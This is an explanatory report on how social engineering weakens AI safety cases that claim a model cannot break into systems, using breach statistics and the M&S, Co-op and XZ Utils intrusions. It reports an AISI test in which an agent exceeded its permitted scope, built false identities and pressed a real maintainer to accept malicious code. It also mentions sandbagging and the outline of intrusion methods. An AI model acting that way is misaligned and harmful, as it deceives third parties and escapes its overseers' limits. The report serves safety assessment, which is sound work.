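# Social engineering in claims that an AI model cannot break into systems or buildings

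## What social engineering is, and what it means to claim that a model cannot break in

Social engineering means manipulating a person into giving access or information, or doing something else that helps an intruder. Intruders can use it instead of defeating software or locks. For example, an intruder might call a company's help desk, pretend to be an employee and get a new password, then log in to the network without finding any flaw in its software.

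Social engineering complicates the assessment of AI models because language models mainly produce convincing text. A model that fails every hacking test might still get into a system by persuading someone to reset a password. Companies that build AI models, and the institutes that test them, sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it could not carry out a serious intrusion. They usually support this argument with tests of technical hacking skill, such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a program.

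### The terms

Some definitions of social engineering are broader than others. The glossary entry *social engineering* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several. The narrowest covers only attempts to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password. The broadest adds unauthorised access and fraud. The difference matters in a safety argument because a person can help an intruder without revealing anything. For example, a finance clerk might approve a payment, an administrator might switch off a second login check, or a programmer might accept a stranger's change to the code. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering* (2026), an entry in the standard catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, covers all of these. It includes user actions that lead to unauthorised access, approval of changes, disclosure of sensitive information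 or the running of the intruder's instructions. The term also applies to buildings, and TechTarget's *What are social engineering attacks?* names physical locations alongside systems and networks.

Phishing, the most familiar form of social engineering, uses a message that poses as legitimate to get the recipient to click a link, run something or hand over credentials (a username and password, or anything else that proves identity to a system). An example is an email that appears to come from a payroll provider and leads to a copy of its login page. Phishing aimed at a particular person, company or industry is usually called spearphishing. Voice phishing is done by phone, as when a caller who claims to work in technical support asks an employee for a login code. The caller can be automated, since MITRE ATT&CK counts robocalls alongside live callers and call centres.

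Pretexting means building trust with an invented identity or situation so that the target does what the intruder needs. For example, a supposed recruiter might correspond with an engineer for a month about a job that does not exist, and learn which systems the engineer's team runs. Pretexting overlaps with phishing, but VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents, distinguishes it by the invented scenario. Under the VERIS wording in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1598.001 Spearphishing Service*, a fake login page on its own is not pretexting. The distinction matters when testing AI models because phishing can succeed with one good message, while pretexting may need a consistent character over weeks of conversation. A model's phishing results are therefore little evidence of how well it can carry out pretexting.

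An insider is someone with legitimate access whom an intruder deceives, bribes or coerces into helping, or who gets the job under a false identity. A system administrator who sells her login to a criminal group is an insider, and so is a remote developer who applied under another person's name. Bribery involves no trick, so "deception" is too narrow a word for the whole field. The broader term "human route" means gaining access through a person's action, while "technical route" means gaining it by defeating software or hardware.

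### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE ATT&CK sorts techniques into fifteen tactics, each defined by the intruder's immediate purpose. The tactics can be grouped into four stages. During reconnaissance, the intruder gathers information about the target and sets up the accounts or servers the operation will need. Initial access is the first foothold in the target's systems. Movement inside is the long middle of the operation, when the intruder runs code, keeps the foothold, gains higher permissions, steals passwords, avoids detection and spreads to other machines. The effect is what the intruder came for, such as stolen data, a disabled system or money. Real intrusions do not always follow this order, and an intruder may return to reconnaissance several times.

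MITRE ATT&CK lists phishing as one of eleven techniques for initial access, alongside exploiting flaws in internet-facing software, tampering with a supplier's products and using valid accounts. The phishing variants use attachments, links, third-party services and voice. An intruder who logs in with a real employee's password is using a valid account, but may have tricked the employee into revealing that password a week earlier. ATT&CK records the earlier step separately, under reconnaissance, in *Phishing for Information* (2020), where the sender aims to collect data, often credentials, rather than to get the victim to run malicious code.

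Intruders also use social engineering after they get in. MITRE ATT&CK's *Internal Spearphishing* describes intruders who write to people from inside an organisation they have already compromised. The group Kimsuky did so to move further through its victims' networks, and MuddyWater sent its messages from mailboxes it had taken over. At the effect stage, a person may perform the final act, for example by approving a fraudulent payment. According to ATT&CK's description of impersonation, a form of social engineering, these campaigns often target people whose jobs or access let them carry out the intruder's goal themselves.

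MITRE created its general entry on social engineering in April 2026 and lists it under another tactic, stealth. An authorised user's actions leave few technical traces because they resemble ordinary work.

### The inability claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft already write them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI developers could do the same. Under its proposal, developers would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%.

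They sort the possible arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), may be in jail (control), or may simply not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security service may say that the diamond is secure, and the owner has reason to believe it (deference). For an AI model, a control argument relies on safeguards such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. A trustworthiness argument relies on evidence that the model behaves well although it could do harm, and a deference argument relies on what a credible AI adviser says.

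An inability claim is the claim that a model could not cause a particular harm even with no safeguards in place, because it lacks the capability. Clymer and colleagues argue that the claim should hold even if the developer published the model for anyone to download and removed every restriction. A report that a model refuses to write phishing emails therefore does not support an inability claim, since refusal is a behaviour that users may find a way around.

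Comparing a language model to an infant is slightly misleading, though. An infant can neither climb through the window nor talk the guard into opening the door, but a model that lacks the technical skill to break in might still be able to persuade someone to let it in. Technical hacking tests examine only the technical skill.

The steps of the argument show where this does damage. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a red team (people who play the attacker) first works out how users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks, tests whose results stand in for real-world capability, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies the team found. The system must fail even after evaluators have trained it to pass, and the developer must show that it will keep failing throughout the deployment. The red team must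 also be about as good at finding strategies as real attackers are. Clymer and colleagues concede that this last requirement could be hard to justify, since no red team will think of everything.

Social engineering can make the argument fail at its first step, if the red team lists only technical strategies. The argument can also fail at the next step, if the list is broad but every proxy task is technical, because failing the tasks then no longer implies failing at the strategy. One of the paper's own examples has this weakness. In it, the harm is that an AI system steals the weights of more powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained model), the strategy is to gain unauthorised access to the laboratory's servers through the network, and the proxy task is to identify authentication vulnerabilities from a list of relevant information. A system could fail that task and still obtain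 an engineer's credentials under a good pretext. Clymer and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and their scheme allows a second proxy task for persuasion, but somebody has to think of adding it.

### How evaluators gather the evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops the inability argument for cyberattacks. It uses risk models, each of which is a specified combination of threat actor, method of attack and target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the AI system's help to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. A risk model could also describe a fraudster with no programming skill who telephones a hospital's help desk.

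The usual proxy for hacking skill is the capture-the-flag task, in which the participant must find a hidden string in a target system. Scoring is simple because the participant either finds the string or does not. A cyber range is a larger, simulated network for testing attacks with many steps. Persuasion tests have no equivalent of the hidden string, and whether an attempt works depends on who receives it.

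Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than without it. In the example from Goemans and colleagues, uplift becomes worrying when it makes a non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators can measure uplift by giving the model to some participants and withholding it from others.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability. It matters most for inability claims, because a single success proves that a model can do something, whereas a failure may only mean that the evaluators prompted it badly or that it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning, or further training, on examples that the red team produces by doing the proxy tasks itself. They also recommend a margin of safety, meaning that the model should fail easier versions of the task too, so that a modest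 improvement after release does not overturn the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to state openly in the safety case any reasons why the evidence might fail to support a claim, which are called defeaters. An obvious example is that the evaluators did not test whether the model could get in by manipulating people.

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early safety cases for the most capable models will likely rely on inability claims, but these are unlikely to remain the main focus in the long run. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies the same kinds of argument to the manipulation of people, makes a similar forecast and extends it to control. Control arguments assume that the red team's attacks are at least as strong as the system's own would be, which becomes hard to defend once the system manipulates people as well as human experts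 do.

Inability claims still matter, though in a smaller role. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which co-wrote the cyber template, expects arguments about safeguards to depend on them. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. A gap in the inability claim is therefore also a gap in the arguments that replace it.

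### Misuse, and models that act on their own

Clymer and colleagues consider catastrophes that people cause by misusing an AI system, catastrophes that a system causes by acting autonomously, and mixtures of the two. What a test of social engineering has to measure depends on the kind of catastrophe.

In misuse, a person with bad intentions uses the model as a tool. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) records a recent AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A person misusing a model brings things it may lack, such as a phone line, a bank account or someone who can enter a building. The right measure is uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what the person could do without it. A model that could never run a deception from beginning to end might still provide a good deal of uplift.

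A model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes has no human accomplice to do the parts of a break-in that it cannot, so it should be judged by what it can do alone, with the accounts and network access it has or can get. But it may be able to reach its developer's own staff, who work with it every day and have some reason to trust it.

Until recently this second threat was largely theoretical. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from July 2026, when the institute ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare the ranges. The models had open internet access, and their developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous behaviour) were switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent (a model that works through a task by itself over many steps) took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's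 GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

The agent had not been instructed either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own set-up. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, although in some runs it behaved this way even when it had everything it needed. AISI cannot yet determine when the agent understood that its actions were real. The agent exceeded its limits while pursuing the goal AISI had given it, which is less serious than having hostile aims of its own.

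The incident is weak evidence of persuasive ability, since the attempt failed and a success rate can't be estimated from one maintainer's refusal. It is better evidence about testing. AISI had built the exercise to measure hacking, but an agent tried social engineering on its own, and the range had no way to score the attempt. Anyone who writes or judges a claim that a model cannot break in therefore has to decide whether persuasive ability counts as offensive cyber capability, whether existing tests cover it, and what the claim should say about it.

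## Find out how often intruders go through people

How much an untested skill matters depends partly on how often real intruders use it. Security professionals often say that most breaches depend on manipulating someone. If that were true, a developer who tested only hacking skill would have left out the main way in. The best-known figure supporting this claim comes from Verizon, a US telecommunications company that publishes a yearly count of data breaches.

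The latest edition, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Its data cover the period from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the cases, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers.

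Verizon found the human element in 62% of these breaches. The most common form of initial access was exploiting a vulnerability, at 31%, followed by phishing at 16%, credential abuse (logging in with someone else's credentials) at 13% and pretexting at 6%. Phishing and pretexting, which both rely on deception, total 22%, far below 62%.

### What the 62% contains

The human element covers any breach in which a person's unintentional action played a part, at any stage. Verizon refers readers to earlier editions for details. The 2025 edition, whose chart DomainTools reproduces, put the human element at 60% of breaches. Its components were credential abuse (32%), social actions such as phishing and pretexting (23%), errors (14%), and interaction with malware (7%).

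These parts add up to 76%, 16 points more than the whole, because one breach can belong to several parts. For example, a breach in which the intruder phishes a password and then logs in with it counts under both social actions and credential abuse. If no breach belonged to more than two parts, 16% of all breaches belonged to exactly two.

Errors are things like an email sent to the wrong person or a database left open to the internet, where nobody has manipulated anyone. Subtracting the 14% from the 60% leaves 46% of breaches with a human element and no error. Even if deception lay behind all of those, it would account for fewer than half of all breaches, unless it also lay behind some of the errors.

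Some intruders get a password without social engineering. They collect it with an infostealer (malware that copies saved logins), guess it, or buy it. Verizon found that criminals who sell access to company networks typically charged around $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's.

The same subtraction is less conclusive for 2026. Errors fell to about 8% of breaches, which leaves roughly 54% with a human element and no error. Deception could be behind most breaches only if it accounted for 50 of those 54 points, but Verizon recorded a social action in only 21% of breaches. Some deception surely goes unrecorded, but it is hard to believe that more than half does.

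The share of breaches involving the human element doesn't show how those breaches happened. In its executive summary, Verizon puts that share at 71% in Asia and the Pacific and 70% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. But in Asia and the Pacific, 25% of breaches began with credential abuse and 15% with phishing, compared with 6% and 28% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In public administration the human element's share was 69%, partly because government offices send so much correspondence that some of it goes to the wrong people.

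For judging an AI model, the 62% is also too narrow because it leaves out deliberate misuse by insiders, such as an employee copying files in return for a bribe.

### From the whole intrusion to its first step

Verizon's other percentages differ from the 62% in what they count and in the set of breaches they refer to.

| Share | What Verizon counts | Breaches in the base |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | A person's unintentional action, at any stage | All breaches |
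| 39% | Credential abuse, at any stage | 19,905, without errors and insider misuse |
| 31% | Exploited vulnerability as the first known step | 20,023, without errors and insider misuse |
| 21% | A social action, at any stage | 22,624 |
| 17% | Breaches classed under the social engineering pattern | 22,624 |
| 16% | Phishing as the first known step | 20,023, without errors and insider misuse |
| 13% | Credential abuse as the first known step | 20,023, without errors and insider misuse |
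| 6% | Pretexting as the first known step | 20,023, without errors and insider misuse |

The entry figures leave out about 2,600 breaches, nearly all of them errors or misuse by insiders. Phishing and pretexting together were the way in for 22% of the rest, or about 4,400 breaches, which is just under 20% of the full set. That is close to the 21% of breaches in which Verizon found a social action at any point, which suggests that intruders who deceive someone usually do so at the start.

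The four named forms of entry add up to only 66% because Verizon's chart shows a selection. The missing third can't include much recorded deception, since social actions appear in only 21% of all breaches. On the generous assumption that every entry by credential abuse also began with a trick, deception would have started 35% of the breaches in the base.

Most breaches therefore involve a person in Verizon's sense, but on the recorded evidence about one in five begins with deception, and more begin with software flaws than with phishing and pretexting combined. A developer who quotes the 62% as evidence about social engineering overstates its frequency roughly threefold.

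Verizon labels each breach with the pattern that fits it best overall. A ransomware attack that began with a phone call can therefore end up under "system intrusion", which is presumably why social actions appear in 21% of breaches but the social engineering pattern covers only 17%. The executive summary gives the social engineering pattern as 16% in its text and 17% in its opening chart. The full report lists 3,814 such breaches out of 22,624, or 16.9%, so the text probably dropped the decimals and the chart rounded up. The same seems to have happened to system intrusion, which is 60% in the text and 61% in the chart, and works out at 60.8%.

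The figures can also change just because the categories do. Verizon added pretexting as an entry route in 2026, and says that credential abuse would otherwise have been 16%, not 13%. In the reclassified cases, the intruder had talked to somebody first and then logged in. So the share of credential abuse that looks purely technical depends on how far back investigators can trace each intrusion.

Verizon's own figures don't support the claim on its web page for the 2026 edition that "hackers are shifting their focus from tricking people to exploiting systems". Exploited vulnerabilities rose from 20% to 31%, but phishing stayed at 16%. The drop was in credential abuse, which fell from 22% to 16% on the old method of counting. One chapter of the report puts pretexting's share at about the same level as the year before, while another describes a substantial increase.

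Counting only breaches also leaves out some deception. A company can lose a lot of money to a fraudulent payment without disclosing any data. Of the 5,302 incidents that Verizon classed as social engineering, 28% were not confirmed breaches, compared with 4% for system intrusion. Verizon also excludes attacks on individuals that it can't tie to an organisation, which leaves out most consumer fraud.

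### Why other counts differ

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on a different set of cases, from more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's incident-response business in 2025. Where investigators could identify how the intruders first got in, exploits were the most common route at 32%, almost the same share as in Verizon's data. Voice phishing came second with 11%, followed by footholds that another group had already established (10%), stolen credentials (9%), compromised websites (8%), email phishing (6%), insiders (6%) and compromised suppliers (5%).

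Voice and email phishing together account for 17% in Mandiant's data, a little below Verizon's 22%, but the mix is reversed. Phishing outnumbers pretexting by more than two to one in Verizon's data, while voice phishing outnumbers email phishing by almost two to one in Mandiant's.

Part of this comes from differing definitions. Verizon uses "phishing" for an email or text that works without further contact from the attacker. It uses "pretexting" when the attacker interacts with the victim, as in voice phishing or a drawn-out email exchange. Mandiant separates voice phishing from email phishing. It also files ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades the visitor to run a harmful command, under "other". That category makes up 13% of cases, so some deception isn't counted in the 17%.

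Mandiant and Verizon also count different kinds of cases. Mandiant reports on targeted attacks that its own staff investigated, and organisations tend to call in such a firm when an intrusion is serious or hard to understand. Verizon pools cases from many contributors, and for 2026 it expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware groups. A single campaign that exploits one flaw can add hundreds of victims, each counted as a breach, while a caller has to persuade each company's staff separately. The rise in exploited vulnerabilities from 20% to 31% in Verizon's data may partly reflect this change in collection, though the high level seems real because Mandiant's figure is similar, at 32%.

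Mandiant's trend is steadier evidence because the firm compares its own caseload from year to year. Email phishing fell from 22% of its cases in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Over the same years, intruders used voice calls and messaging apps more. Mandiant attributes much of the voice phishing to a few persistent groups, so two or three arrests or imitators could quickly change its share of cases.

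The type of target matters even more. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's separate figures for intrusions into cloud services: voice phishing 23%, compromised suppliers 17%, stolen credentials 16%, email phishing 15%, insiders 14% and exploits only 6%. Voice and email phishing add up to 38%, or 52% with insiders. Someone writing a safety argument about theft from cloud accounts could therefore fairly say that most such intrusions went through people, but this would be wrong about intrusions in general.

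IBM studied a third set of cases, 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, IBM found phishing by voice or text message in 17% of attacks, and other social engineering, such as impersonating help-desk staff, in 13%. The 17% is well above Mandiant's 11%, but Mandiant's figure covers only voice phishing. It is unclear whether IBM could count one attack under both headings, so the two percentages can't safely be added.

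All three sources cover only breaches that someone discovered and investigated. Verizon leaves unknown details out of its calculations, and Mandiant's percentages cover only cases where the method of entry is known. The unknown cases may involve deception more often than the known ones, because an exploited server often leaves traces in its logs, while a phone call to a help desk may leave only an employee's memory of it. If so, every count of deception is somewhat too low, by an amount nobody has measured.

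### Phone and text lures against email

Many companies send their own staff simulated phishing messages to see who falls for them. From these exercises, Verizon calculated a median success rate of 1.4% for email campaigns and about 2% for campaigns by phone, text message or emails that ask the recipient to call back. Verizon lists the relative difference of about 40% among its main findings, but the absolute difference is about 0.6 percentage points.

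The email figure comes from 8,395 campaigns and the phone figure from 35, because few companies run simulations by phone. Verizon itself notes that the phone sample is small. Nobody randomly assigned employees to email or phone, so the phone campaigns may also have gone to different companies or used better stories. The figures reasonably suggest that people are less wary on the phone, but they are weak evidence of how much less.

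Phishing can still work often at rates this low, because an intruder may need only one person to respond. If 100 employees receive a message and each has an independent 1.4% chance (the median) of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%. At 2% it is about 87%. But real employees' responses aren't independent, since one may warn the others, and a click doesn't always give the intruder a way in.

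### What breach frequencies can support

Breach counts are good evidence of which routes attackers find easy. Exploiting known flaws is easy partly because organisations are slow to fix them. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they had from the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. A high share of breaches through exploits therefore reflects the defenders' backlog as well as the attackers' skill. If companies patched faster, some intruders would presumably turn to deceiving people by telephone without having become any more persuasive.

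Breach counts are poor evidence of how well a given route works, because they include only successful attacks. If 22% of breaches began with deception, intruders could have tried it rarely and usually succeeded, or tried it constantly and almost always failed.

These figures are not evidence of what an AI model can do, because the intruders were people, who can hold a conversation, buy a stolen login or hire a native speaker to make the calls. If a model fails every test of exploiting software, the 31% for exploits describes a route it can't use. Its developer therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the ability that matters most just because exploits are the most common way in. The risk depends on how often the model could get in by the other routes, which can't be inferred from the habits of human criminals.

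The counts also can't show how the most damaging intrusions began, because each breach counts once, whether it exposes one misaddressed letter or stops a car maker's production for five weeks. Some evidence suggests that deception accounts for a larger share of the worst cases. Verizon added pretexting to its list of entry routes because a significant number of high-profile ransomware attacks had begun that way, although its overall share was only 6%. The cost figures are less clear. ASIS International's article links impersonation to the most damaging breaches, but puts the average cost at $5.29 million for voice and text phishing and $5.23 million for help-desk-style impersonation, both below the $6 million in its headline.

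Verizon has some evidence on criminals who use AI, from a collaboration with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The data cover 793 users whom Anthropic sanctioned between March 2025 and February 2026 for malicious cyber activity. Phishing made up 44% of the initial access techniques they sought help with, and exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32%. But phishing's share of actual breaches has barely moved in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write fluent messages without raising their success rate.

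That reading is plausible but not the only one. A share can stay level while the number of attacks grows if other routes grow too, and exploits grew a great deal. The 793 users were also the ones Anthropic caught, and it rated fewer than 1% of them as a high or critical risk. The most capable groups may use AI for deception quite differently.

The age of the data is also a problem. In *M-Trends 2026* Mandiant wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Verizon's cases end in October 2025, and its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), states that they predate the latest advances in frontier models. Verizon's comments on those advances mainly concern the technical route. It expects AI to uncover many more software flaws and advises companies to prepare for a large number of patches.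 Those flaws could further raise the share of breaches that begin with exploits, at least until companies install the patches. On the human route, voice phishing mainly takes the caller's time, and a model that can hold a convincing phone conversation would remove that requirement. The two changes would push the percentages in opposite directions, and nobody yet has a full year of 2026 breach data to show which is stronger.

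## Trace which steps of an intrusion a person can supply

Breach counts mostly describe how an intrusion began, but a claim that a model cannot break in has to cover the whole intrusion. One way to check such a claim is to list the steps of a particular attack and mark each as technical only, human only, or open to either.

### How to mark the steps

The steps of an intrusion are easiest to list backwards. The assessor starts with the event that completes the harm, such as the encryption of a company's servers or the arrival of a payment in the wrong account. They ask what the intruder must already have for that event to happen, then what the intruder needed before that, until the answer is something anyone could do, such as reading a company's website. Working backwards makes it harder to end the list at the login, which is only the start of most intrusions.

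The assessor then asks two questions about each step. Could the intruder do it by operating or defeating software or hardware, without help from anyone with legitimate access? Could someone with legitimate access do it for the intruder, knowingly or not? If only the first answer is yes, the step is technical only. If only the second is yes, it is human only. If both are yes, it is open to either. If both are no, the attack fails at that step and the assessor should look for a different attack.

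The second question needs a restriction because a deceived administrator could in principle do almost anything on a network. The assessor should be able to name the job of the person who would do the step and a request that this person might grant on an ordinary working day. Help-desk staff reset passwords routinely, so an intruder can usually obtain a login either by technical means or by deceiving someone. A retailer's staff would not write ransomware (malware that encrypts files until the victim pays) at a caller's request, so producing it is a technical step only, though an intruder may get it from someone else.

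It also helps to note what an intruder needs to deceive a person into supplying a step. Posing as an employee takes some facts about that employee, but posing as a programmer may take real programming, in which case a model that can't program can't carry out the deception.

An intruder needs only one route through a step that is open to either, but has to complete every step in the chain. Entry is often open to either, while the later steps are mostly technical, so many intrusions have this form:

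(technical entry OR human entry) AND movement inside AND effect

A model that fails a test of breaking into software could still get in by manipulating a person. Its failure blocks the attack only if the same inability also prevents a later step that no person could do for the intruder. Any estimate of the probability of an intrusion has to account for both ways in and for the later steps.

### Marks and Spencer, April 2025

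The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) has publicly described the 2025 attack on its systems only in outline. The Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records what M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told members of the UK Parliament on 8 July 2025. The intruders got in on 17 April through what he called "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a particular individual and had that person's details, and a third party was also involved in the entry. M&S discovered them on the afternoon of 19 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend, and made the attack public on 22 April. The intruders first contacted the company about a week after they got in.

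Norman believed two loosely connected parties were responsible: the attack's instigator and DragonForce, a ransomware operation he thought was based in Asia. Krebs (2025) reported in *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* that investigators had linked the attack to Scattered Spider, a loose English-speaking group that often impersonates employees to deceive IT help desks. British police had just arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on the retailers M&S, the Co-op and Harrods.

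M&S gave investigators the details of the intruders' path through its systems but didn't share them with Parliament. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory from agencies in four countries, updated in July 2025, describes how the group usually works. The third row of the table below relies on that description, so it may not match what happened at M&S.

| Step | Mark | What is known |
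|---|---|---|
| Learn whom to impersonate | Either | The intruders had a real person's details |
| Get into the network | Either | Impersonation on 17 April, with a third party involved |
| Gain higher permissions | Either | Scattered Spider contacts staff through internal communication tools |
| Find and reach valuable systems | Technical only | M&S had old and new systems that were hard to separate |
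| Copy data or encrypt servers | Technical only | Norman believed that DragonForce took part |
| Get the company to pay | Human only | M&S won't discuss its dealings with the intruders |

Because they used deception, the intruders did not need the skill to find and exploit a flaw in the company's outer defences. Deception also got them past ordinary protections, which Norman said included password controls and a second login check. He pointed out that 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on the company's systems, and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. The intruders could also have avoided needing that skill by buying a stolen login, which the FBI and its partners report Scattered Spider sometimes does.

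Most of the work after entry was still technical. According to the advisory, the group installs remote-management software to keep its access, maps the network's users and machines, and looks for backups and stored passwords. It then copies large amounts of data and sometimes encrypts the servers. Members have also used deception at this stage by joining the victim's conference calls about the intrusion, probably to find out how the security team was hunting them.

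Much of Scattered Spider's technical work after it gets into a network resembles system administration. The group relies heavily on legitimate tools that companies use to manage their own computers, which helps it avoid detection. A model that can't discover new software flaws may still know how to run a corporate network, which is much of what these steps require. The assessor should therefore record which technical skill each step needs.

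M&S estimated that the attack would reduce profit by about £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Online clothing orders stopped for seven weeks, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026). Norman put the lost profit from online trading at roughly £10 million a week, so seven weeks explain only about £70 million. The rest presumably came from disrupted stock and from goods that the company had to mark down or throw away.

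The final accounts are roughly consistent with the estimate. Marks & Spencer's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show adjusted profit before tax of £671.4 million, down from £881.1 million. The fall of about £210 million would have been about £310 million without £100 million of insurance money, though other things also affected the year's profit. The company separately recorded another £131.3 million of costs from the incident.

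Some of this disruption came from M&S shutting down many of its own systems to contain the attack. Its corporate affairs director told Parliament that more than half of the company's systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack. The intruders needed enough control to make a shutdown the sensible response, which may take less skill than disabling every system themselves. If the harm in a safety argument is financial loss, the technical steps after entry may be easier than the phrase "ransomware attack" suggests.

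### The same way in at the Co-op

Intruders got into the Co-op, a British food retailer and funeral business, in a similar way eight days later, but the outcome was different. Its chief digital information officer, Rob Elsey, told the same Business and Trade Sub-Committee that on 25 April the intruders impersonated an employee, answered the security questions and got the account reset. They began to misuse the account about an hour later. The company's defences detected this within minutes, and staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts.

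The intruders still had software inside the network. The following Thursday, it tried to contact an outside site. Elsey said this is the stage when an attacker downloads ransomware. The Co-op blocked the connection, rebuilt about 40 key pieces of equipment and restored service after around two weeks. The intruders never deployed ransomware, and the company says it did not pay or speak to them.

The human step worked at both companies, but the attackers got much further at M&S. Elsey credited several layers of defence and a network divided into separate zones, while Norman said that M&S's mix of old and new systems made its network harder to divide. These are only two incidents, and luck may have played a part, but they support the claim that deceiving a help desk isn't enough to complete a ransomware attack.

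But the intruders did copy Co-op members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth. If the harm is theft of personal data, the Co-op attack succeeded, and it needed fewer technical steps than encrypting the network would have. Disruption is an intermediate case, since the company had to use continuity plans to order food for its shops. The number of technical steps that remain after the same entry therefore depends on which harm the assessor specified at the start.

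### The XZ Utils backdoor, 2021–2024

In the attack on XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems include, the human step took more than a year and itself required technical skill. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) divides the attack into five stages: building trust, preparation, injecting the backdoor, deployment and exploitation. The backdoor, a hidden way past a system's normal checks, would have let whoever held a particular secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in.

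The attacker used the name Jia Tan. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan sent a harmless first change to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021 and several useful ones after that. From April 2022, people using two other names complained that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow, and pressed him to hand over control. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby, that his capacity was limited and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The complainers' email addresses don't seem to appear anywhere else online, so they were probably invented. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly.

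The next year went into preparation. In June 2023 another apparently invented contributor supplied a feature that the backdoor would later use. In July Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs for errors, to stop testing that feature. Lins and colleagues explain that a bot labelled the request as ready to accept because Jia Tan was now a recognised maintainer of XZ Utils, and the change went through quickly. Because Collin had already trusted Jia Tan with that role, Jia Tan did not have to win Google's trust separately.

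On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to the project, hiding it in files that looked like test data. Version 5.6.0 followed a day later, and its release package contained an altered build script that people reading only the public code would not have seen, because it was missing there. Jia Tan and the earlier helper then urged several Linux distributions (organisations that assemble and publish Linux systems) to adopt the new versions. More unknown names turned up in support of the request to Debian, one of the largest distributions.

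Andres Freund, a software developer, exposed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, 29 months after Jia Tan's first contribution. He wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that logins through SSH, the standard program for connecting to remote servers, were using too much computing time. On his machine, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it.

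Most of the potential damage never happened. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. But Freund noted that few distributions had adopted the backdoored versions, and those that had mostly used them in pre-release editions. Debian temporarily stopped building new packages while it rebuilt its own machines.

Marking the steps shows how much the deception achieved. An intruder could have gained write access to the code by stealing Collin's login or exploiting a flaw in his computer, but Jia Tan gained it by persuasion, so either a technical attack or a person could supply that step. The same trust made Jia Tan one of the people who approved changes, which removed the need for the skill to get malicious code past independent reviewers. Getting a distribution to adopt a new version is nearly a human-only step,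 since its own maintainers decide what to include.

Building the backdoor was purely technical work, and nobody inside the project could have unwittingly done it for the attacker. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) calls it "incredibly complex". Its builders had to know that some distributions modify SSH so that it indirectly loads the compression library, which SSH doesn't otherwise use. According to Freund, the hidden code ran only when someone built a package for a particular kind of Linux system, and it checked for some tools that investigators use.

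The operation failed on its technical side while the deception was still working. The first version of the backdoor caused errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory, and Jia Tan had to disguise the correction as a routine repair. On 29 February 2024, an unrelated developer proposed a change that would have cut the link between SSH and the library, which may have hurried the attackers. Collin evidently still suspected nothing on 20 March, nine days before Freund's announcement, when he proposed Jia Tan as joint maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

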